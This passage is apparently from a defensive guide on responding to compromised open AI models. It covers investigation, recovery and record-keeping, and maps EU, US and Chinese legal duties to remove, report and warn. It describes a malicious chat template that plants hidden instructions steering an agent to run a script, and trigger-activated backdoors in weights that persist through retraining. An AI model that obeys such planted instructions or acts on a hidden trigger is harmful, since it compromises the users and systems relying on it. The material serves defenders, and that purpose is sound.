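The harm from the template comes from what the model's answers led a person or an agent to do. The template probably didn't infect the computer directly, because programs such as llama.cpp run it in a restricted engine. Düzgün notes that the usual tricks for reaching the operating system don't work there.

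An agent with access to a command line therefore needs a much closer check. In the timdedid case, the trigger "What is" is so common that an agent in daily use has almost certainly received it. Investigators should read the agent's command log, look for `payload.ps1` in the Windows temporary folder, and search for connections to the hacked website. They should also review any code the agent wrote and any accounts it could use. If the agent ran the script, the machine needs the same treatment as any other machine infected with malware. Because the script's purpose is unknown, investigators have no list of what it may have stolen.

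A saved chat may look normal because the inserted text never appears in the chat window. But a template normally produces the same output for the same conversation, so an investigator can pass old conversations through a saved copy of the malicious template to see which ones received the hidden instruction. This is done in isolation and without running the model. It narrows the search but doesn't show whether the model obeyed the instruction.

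### When the backdoor is in the weights

The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, lists several ways to recover from a compromised model.

| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the model | Few people depend on it | The service ends |
| Replace it with an earlier revision or a different model | A clean revision or a good alternative exists | Products may behave differently and need new tests |
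| Retrain it | The company's own training gave the model much of its value | It takes time and money, and the training data needs checking too |
| Restrict it | Stopping at once would do serious harm | The backdoor is still there |

Replacing the model is usually best, especially if someone hijacked a good model and an earlier revision is clean. Retraining should start from clean weights. NCSC NZ suggests that fine-tuning, compressing or pruning a model (removing some of its weights) can reduce some kinds of poisoning, but the backdoors in Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models persisted through further training.

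Restricting the model is acceptable only for a short time. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends disabling an agent's tools during an incident, which limits the damage even if someone uses the trigger. Filtering out the trigger phrase protects less well, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger sometimes activated the backdoor.

The company also has to review what the model has already produced, which is much easier if it knows the trigger. Suppose it has logs of 200,000 conversations, 40 of which contain the trigger. A text search for the trigger finds those 40, whereas a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about an 18% chance of including even one of them. If the company doesn't know the trigger, it makes more sense to start with the outputs that could do the most damage, such as code that went into a product or actions an agent took.

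Rerunning old prompts is a poor substitute for logs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends saving the original outputs because a model may answer the same prompt differently.

Every derivative of the model needs testing too. The model's answers may also have been saved in an agent's memory or a company knowledge base, or used to train another model. A model trained on those answers could have learned the bad behaviour even though it contains none of the original weights. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends resetting an affected system's memory, but investigators should save a copy first.

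### A model fetched three weeks ago

A fictional company with 200 employees makes a program that sorts insurance claims. On 23 November it reads an advisory about a small open model that one of its engineers downloaded on 2 November. An attacker had hijacked the model developer's account and published a revision with a Python script that stole passwords and keys. The script ran whenever someone loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on.

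The advisory gives the revision's commit hash and the script's SHA-256 hash. Staff search the cache on every machine for a snapshot with that commit hash. They also hash Python files in other folders and find a renamed copy on a production server. Altogether they find six copies.

| Where | Revision | What the records show | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's laptop | Malicious | The engineer loaded the model on 2 November with the setting on | Wipe the laptop and change everything stored on it |
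| Training server | Malicious | A job loaded the model on 5 November with the setting on | The same |
| Production server without internet access | Malicious | The server loads the model every night with the setting on | Wipe it. Its keys probably didn't get out, but replacing them is still sensible |
| Colleague's laptop | Malicious | No program loaded the model | Delete the copy |
| Two other laptops | Older and clean | The engineers used the model normally | None |

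Some versions of Transformers save such scripts before asking for consent, so the company relies on the colleague's command history and notebooks to check that the script never ran.

Staff then search the network logs for connections to the attacker's address. But the company keeps these logs for only 14 days, so they start on 9 November, after the script had run on the laptop and the training server. The company can't tell whether anything was stolen, so it has to assume that something was.

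Next, staff trace what the company built with the model. Version 4 of the claims program, released on 12 November, contains a fine-tuned copy. The original weights file has the same hash in the malicious revision and the last clean one, so the attacker didn't change it. But the company fine-tuned the model on an infected server, so it decides to repeat the training on a rebuilt machine and release the result as version 5.

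Version 4 is still running at customers' offices. OWASP advises checking which important processes depend on a model before taking it offline. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example plan, engineers take the model offline, the incident leader is accountable for the decision, and the legal team advises. Agreeing on these roles in advance avoids an argument while customers wait.

The training server also held a key to the storage where customers keep their claims. Staff cancel the key and read the storage's access logs from 5 November onwards. The company needs to tell customers about this even if it finds no misuse, because some of them may have put passwords in those files. NIST's guidance includes notifying affected third parties as legal and contractual rules require. A useful message includes the dates, what the attacker could have reached, what the company doesn't know, and an instruction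 to install version 5 when it arrives.

Before wiping anything, staff save the malicious revision, copies of the affected disks, the job records and the access logs. The hub has disabled the repository, so the company may not be able to download the revision again. OWASP recommends keeping evidence in storage that nobody can alter afterwards. Staff also write down who copied each item and when. NIST notes that most malware cases don't lead to prosecution, so staff don't always need to handle evidence to the standard a court would require, but customers and insurers may ask for proof of what happened.

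### Records that shorten the work

Most of the company's effort went into questions that ordinary records could have answered.

| Record | What it would have shown | What the company did without it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed revision for each project | Which projects could have loaded the malicious revision | Checked the revision on each machine |
| An internal mirror with a download log | Which machines had fetched the model, and when | Searched every computer |
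| A list of models in use, with their hashes and parents | That version 4 contained the model | Traced the product by hand |
| Network logs kept for 30 days | Whether the two machines had contacted the attacker | Assumed that they had |

A company that can add only one of the first three should probably start with the mirror. If every download goes through it, the company can offer only approved revisions, and the download log provides much of the list of models. NCSC NZ recommends a similar registry of tested and approved model versions. After an attack, staff should remove the bad model from the mirror before cleaning individual machines, or those machines may download it again.

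Mirrors also have drawbacks. Someone has to approve new models, and engineers who find this slow may download models directly from public hubs. The company can block direct access to those hubs, but then it has to approve requests quickly enough that people can still work. A list that updates automatically is also more reliable than one that engineers fill in by hand, and NIST recommends automatic updates for software inventories.

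A small team or a person at home doesn't need a mirror. KIberblick suggests writing down each model's commit hash and SHA-256 hash, which takes a minute and makes it easy to check whether a later warning applies to the downloaded copy.

Logs of prompts and answers are very useful for investigating a template or weight backdoor, but they are the hardest records to justify keeping because, as OWASP points out, they may contain confidential information. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text after a few weeks and keep the model's version and the agent's commands for longer, since these would still show which agents used a bad model and what they did with it.

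## Legal duties to remove, report and warn

No law in the European Union or the United States clearly requires a model hub to tell people who have already downloaded a free model that it is malicious. But EU law requires hubs to act on reports of illegal files, and in some cases it requires companies that sell software or hold personal data to warn people. The table gives the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

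| Law | Who is bound | What sets the duty off | Deadline | Must people who already have the file be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Services that store users' files | Knowing that a file is illegal, usually from a report | "Expeditiously" | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 32 | Marketplaces where consumers buy from traders | Learning that a product sold there was illegal | None stated | Yes, consumers who bought it in the past six months |
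| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Software makers and, to a lesser extent, open-source "stewards" | An exploited flaw or a severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Yes, users of the maker's product |
| AI Act (EU), from December 2027 | Companies that market high-risk AI systems | A system that breaks the rules, or a serious incident | Immediately for corrections, usually 15 days for incident reports | Yes, organisations using the system |
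| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organisations that hold personal data | A breach of that data | 72 hours to the authority | No, but people whose data leaked may have to be |
| CIRCIA (US), once its final rule applies | Critical infrastructure companies | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours | No |

### When a hub has to act on a report

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online services generally since February 2024, according to Lexology's *Online Safety Regulation* (2026). The text that the Council of the European Union agreed (2022) also covers companies outside the EU if they have a significant number of users there or aim their service at a member state. It therefore applies to a US company that runs a popular model hub.

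The EU's Digital Services Act defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU or national law, which should include most malware. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to distribute a program designed mainly for attacking computers, if the distributor intends someone to use it that way. Someone who shares a harmless proof of concept may lack that intent, and it is unclear whether a file of backdoored weights counts as a program. Gorwa and Veale (2023) count AI models among the trickiest problems in platform governance, because a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool.

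Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hub isn't liable for an illegal upload it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes the file or disables access to it. The DSA sets no fixed deadline. A report gives the hub this knowledge if a careful host could tell from it that the file is illegal "without a detailed legal examination".

The quality of a report therefore has legal consequences. A report that quotes a script and gives the address to which it sends passwords would probably meet the test. A report based on a scanner score for a model's weights would not, and one based on a working trigger might not. Hubs must let people who report a file submit an explanation, the file's exact address, their name and email address, and a statement that they believe the report is accurate. A researcher who writes to a security team should include all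 of these. The hub then has to confirm receipt and tell the researcher what it decided.

The DSA doesn't require hubs to search for malware, and a hub doesn't lose its protection just because it scans voluntarily. But a scan result can become evidence that the hub knew a model was malicious. If Hugging Face staff had read and understood the hub's own warning on test-lora-weights while the model was still available, the company would have had trouble claiming ignorance. An automatic flag that nobody has read is much weaker evidence.

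When a hub disables a model or suspends an account, it has to give the uploader a specific reason, if it has the uploader's contact details. The explanation is due when the restriction starts, so the hub can disable the model without warning the attacker in advance. The hub also has to state whether a report led to the decision, but it should name the reporter only if strictly necessary. Courts and lawyers generally understand this duty as owed to the uploader, so it doesn't entitle an engineer whose server has stopped working to an explanation.

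Hubs have to report a suspected crime to the police only if it threatens someone's life or safety. Password theft and secret cryptocurrency mining don't normally qualify, but a backdoor in a model that a hospital uses to set drug doses might.

### Whether Hugging Face is an "online platform"

The DSA adds duties for online platforms, which are hosts that also distribute users' files to the public, a definition that fits a model hub well. Hugging Face (2023) told EU officials that it was based in the US and France, hosted AI models and provided social features. ConductAtlas' *DSA Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement for EU Users* (2026) records that, in its content policy, the company also accepts the dispute procedure that the DSA requires of platforms. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that the European Commission pointed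 to the DSA in July 2026 when asked about claims that the hub gave access to tools for making sexual abuse images.

Platforms must let both the uploader and the person who reported a model complain about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months. They can't rely on software alone to decide complaints, and they must respond in a "timely" way, which is vague. A certified outside body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute, but its decision isn't binding.

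Platforms also have to give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise. PyPI has similar trusted reporters but chooses them itself. A security company with trusted flagger status could expect a faster answer about a malicious model, though its report wouldn't disable the model automatically.

The platform rules exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A small hub could therefore operate without a complaints process, but it would still have to accept reports and explain its takedowns.

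The EU can also designate platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users there, which must then assess and reduce the risks their services create. One listed measure is giving users more information, which could include malware warnings. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports 28 designated companies, and Hugging Face doesn't appear to be one of them.

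### Why the duty to warn buyers doesn't cover free models

Article 32 of the DSA comes closest to the needed duty to warn people who have already downloaded a malicious model. A marketplace that learns a trader has sold an illegal product to consumers through its site must notify everyone who bought it in the previous six months and whose contact details it has. It must tell them that the product was illegal, who sold it and what they can do about it. If it can't contact all of them, it must also post this information publicly.

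The rule fits free models poorly. It covers platforms where consumers make contracts with traders, and it protects people who "purchased" something. Nobody buys a free model, many downloaders work for companies and so aren't consumers, and the uploader may not be a trader.

The best counterargument concerns gated models. EU consumer law covers some contracts in which people provide personal data instead of money, and a company that gates its model collects usernames and email addresses. A court might find that a contract exists, but it would still have to treat the download as a purchase, which seems hard to justify.

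Article 32 would cover a hub that let companies sell models to consumers. Victims of the same malware would then have a right to a warning only if they had paid for the model, however little. Hugging Face could follow Article 32 voluntarily without collecting new data, because it only requires a marketplace to warn buyers whose contact details it already has.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is the EU's security law for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These duties cover products that were already on the market.

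Manufacturers have to report severe security incidents and flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers also have to inform affected users and tell them how they can limit the harm.

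In practice, this system doesn't reach anonymous attackers, because they won't report themselves, and it mostly doesn't apply to the hub either. The law, as reproduced online by Springlex (2024), includes a recital (an explanatory paragraph) under which hosting software in an open repository doesn't in itself put it on the market. A hub that supplied software commercially could count as a distributor, but Hogan Lovells points out that distributors aren't directly subject to the reporting duties.

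The CRA has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Another recital in Springlex's copy lists hosting software as one form of such support, but that may not make every model hub a steward. A steward supports the development of specific products, and a hub that lets anyone upload doesn't obviously do that for each of three million models.

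Being a steward would change little in any case. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) states that stewards have to report exploited flaws only as far as they are involved in developing the product. According to Hogan Lovells, they have to report incidents and warn users only when the problem affects systems they provide for developing the software. They also can't be fined under the CRA.

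Hugging Face has a clearer responsibility for software it develops itself, such as Transformers. If attackers began exploiting another flaw like the one that let a configuration file run outside code, the company might have to report it within 24 hours and warn users. Its legal role, as manufacturer or steward, would depend on how it makes money from the library.

The CRA fits hijacked software much better than malicious uploads. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include the introduction or execution of malicious code in a product. The second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, looks like an example, because LiteLLM's own release system published the malware. A company that sold products based on its open model and lost control of its hub account would probably be in the same position. But most of the known malicious models had no honest manufacturer who could issue a warning.

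Weights also may not count as software under the CRA. The definition in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions* refers to "computer code", and a safetensors file contains only numbers. The argument for excluding weights is weaker for a repository with Python scripts or a GGUF file with a chat template. The question hardly matters once a company builds the model into a program it sells, because the CRA then applies to the whole program.

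A manufacturer's reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the problem. A customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the deadline just as a formal notice can, and companies don't have to search all their old products, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Unfortunately, this means a company that doesn't know which models it shipped may have no deadline until somebody tells it, while one with a complete list will recognise a name in an advisory and have 24 hours to report.

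### The AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act mainly regulates providers, the companies that market AI systems under their own names. A hub isn't the provider of the models other people upload. The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform the organisations using the system, which the Act calls deployers.

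These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment. They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

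Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. This duty depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will not apply until the new dates either.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. Stolen passwords alone would seldom qualify, but a hidden trigger that made recruitment software reject women probably would. The Act is therefore better suited to weight and template backdoors than to ordinary malware.

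### Data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the duty to notify on whoever held the stolen data. If an infostealer hidden in a model takes a company's customer records, the company must tell its data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. The hub that distributed the malware has no such duty, because its own data was not breached.

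An employee's saved password is usually personal data, and a stolen database password may give an attacker access to thousands of other people's records. The company has to judge whether anyone is likely to have used a stolen password. This is another reason to keep access logs, since a company without them has no good basis for telling the authority that the risk was low. People who ran the model at home for their own purposes don't have to notify anyone.

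The rules may become looser. A draft by the European Commission (2025) would streamline data-protection law and cyber-incident reporting. The proposal published that November would extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and require reports only for high-risk breaches. Companies have to meet the 72-hour deadline until such a change becomes law.

The GDPR also governs what a hub may record about downloads. An account name or IP address is normally personal data, so the hub needs a legal basis for keeping it. Network security counts as a legitimate interest under the regulation, and a list kept for 30 days to send malware warnings has a good chance of qualifying. A hub that kept everyone's history for years would have a much weaker case. Users can object to such records, and the hub must tell them how long it keeps their data or how it sets that period.

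Under the DSA, authorities can order a hub to hand over information about a user, but only information it has already collected to run its service. The law doesn't require hubs to collect more, and a hub that deletes its download records after 30 days can't be made to produce older ones.

### The United States and China

US law gives hubs less reason than EU law to act on a report. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* contrasts the EU's knowledge test with Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. Section 230 protects websites from most civil claims over what users upload, even after someone has told them about it. It also protects them when they remove harmful material in good faith. Hugging Face can therefore take down malware freely, but no general federal rule sets a deadline for doing so. The Take It Down Act of 2025 does give platforms a deadline of 48 hours to remove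 intimate images published without consent.

CIRCIA, the main federal reporting law, will require companies that run critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This duty starts only when a final rule takes effect. CISA expected to finish the detailed rule in September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still unfinished on 4 September, when *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) described the latest consultations. Once the rule is in effect, a power company that ran a malicious model could have to report it, but a hub would not have to report hosting one.

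Every US state has its own law on data breaches, and some of these laws cover stolen usernames and passwords. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 days. As in Europe, the duty belongs to the organisation that lost the data.

China's Cybersecurity Law addresses distribution more directly. A service that offers software for download must stop serving a user it knows is spreading malicious programs, remove the material, keep records and report to the authorities. If ModelScope's models count as software, it would have these duties, and so a stronger legal reason than an American hub to report the mining campaign to the authorities. This provision doesn't require it to warn people who have already downloaded the models.

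### A German company with a poisoned model

In a hypothetical case, someone uploads a small language model to a US company's hub under an invented name. The repository includes a Python script that steals passwords and keys. A German company with 80 employees builds the model and the script into a program that ranks job applications. Some customers install the program on their own servers. The German company runs it for the others and stores their applicants' CVs.

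On Friday 27 November 2026 a researcher reports the script to the hub, which disables the model that evening. The hub doesn't have to tell the German company. On Monday morning an engineer there reads the researcher's public warning, and by 11:00 staff have confirmed that the script ran on the company's server and on its customers' servers.

| When | Who | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | The hub | Disable the model quickly and send the uploader a reason |
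| Monday 30 November, 11:00 | The German company | The CRA and GDPR deadlines start |
| As soon as possible after that | The German company | Warn customers who installed the program, and tell those whose CVs it stores about the breach |
| Tuesday 1 December, 11:00 | The German company | Send the CRA early warning |
| Thursday 3 December, 11:00 | The German company | Send the fuller CRA report, and report any breach of its own data, such as employees' records, to the data-protection authority |
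| Within 72 hours of hearing from the company | Each customer whose applicants' data was exposed | Report the breach to its own data-protection authority, and tell applicants if the risk to them is high |
| Early January 2027 | The German company | Send the final CRA report |

The customers have their own GDPR deadline because they decide what happens to the applicants' data, while the German company only stores it for them. Their 72 hours normally start when the company tells them about the theft. If the company waits until Thursday to tell them, the applicants may not hear about it until the following week.

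The AI Act adds no duties in this case yet, even though ranking job applicants is a high-risk use. If the same attack happened in January 2028, the Act might also require the company to withdraw or correct the program. A program already on sale before December 2027 would mostly be exempt until its design changed significantly.

From December 2027 the CRA will also require manufacturers to report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, which in this case would be the attacker. The sensible reading is that the manufacturer should contact the hub instead, and a regulator would be unlikely to object.

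German police could ask for the uploader's details, but the hub might have only a disposable email address and the IP address of a rented server. The German company could sue the hub for its losses, though the case would be weak if the hub knew nothing before Friday and acted the same day.

Suppose a student in Berlin had loaded the same model at home two weeks earlier. The German company has to warn its customers, and the customers may have to warn their applicants, but the student is neither a customer nor an applicant. Even if the hub has the student's email address, none of these laws requires it to send a warning.
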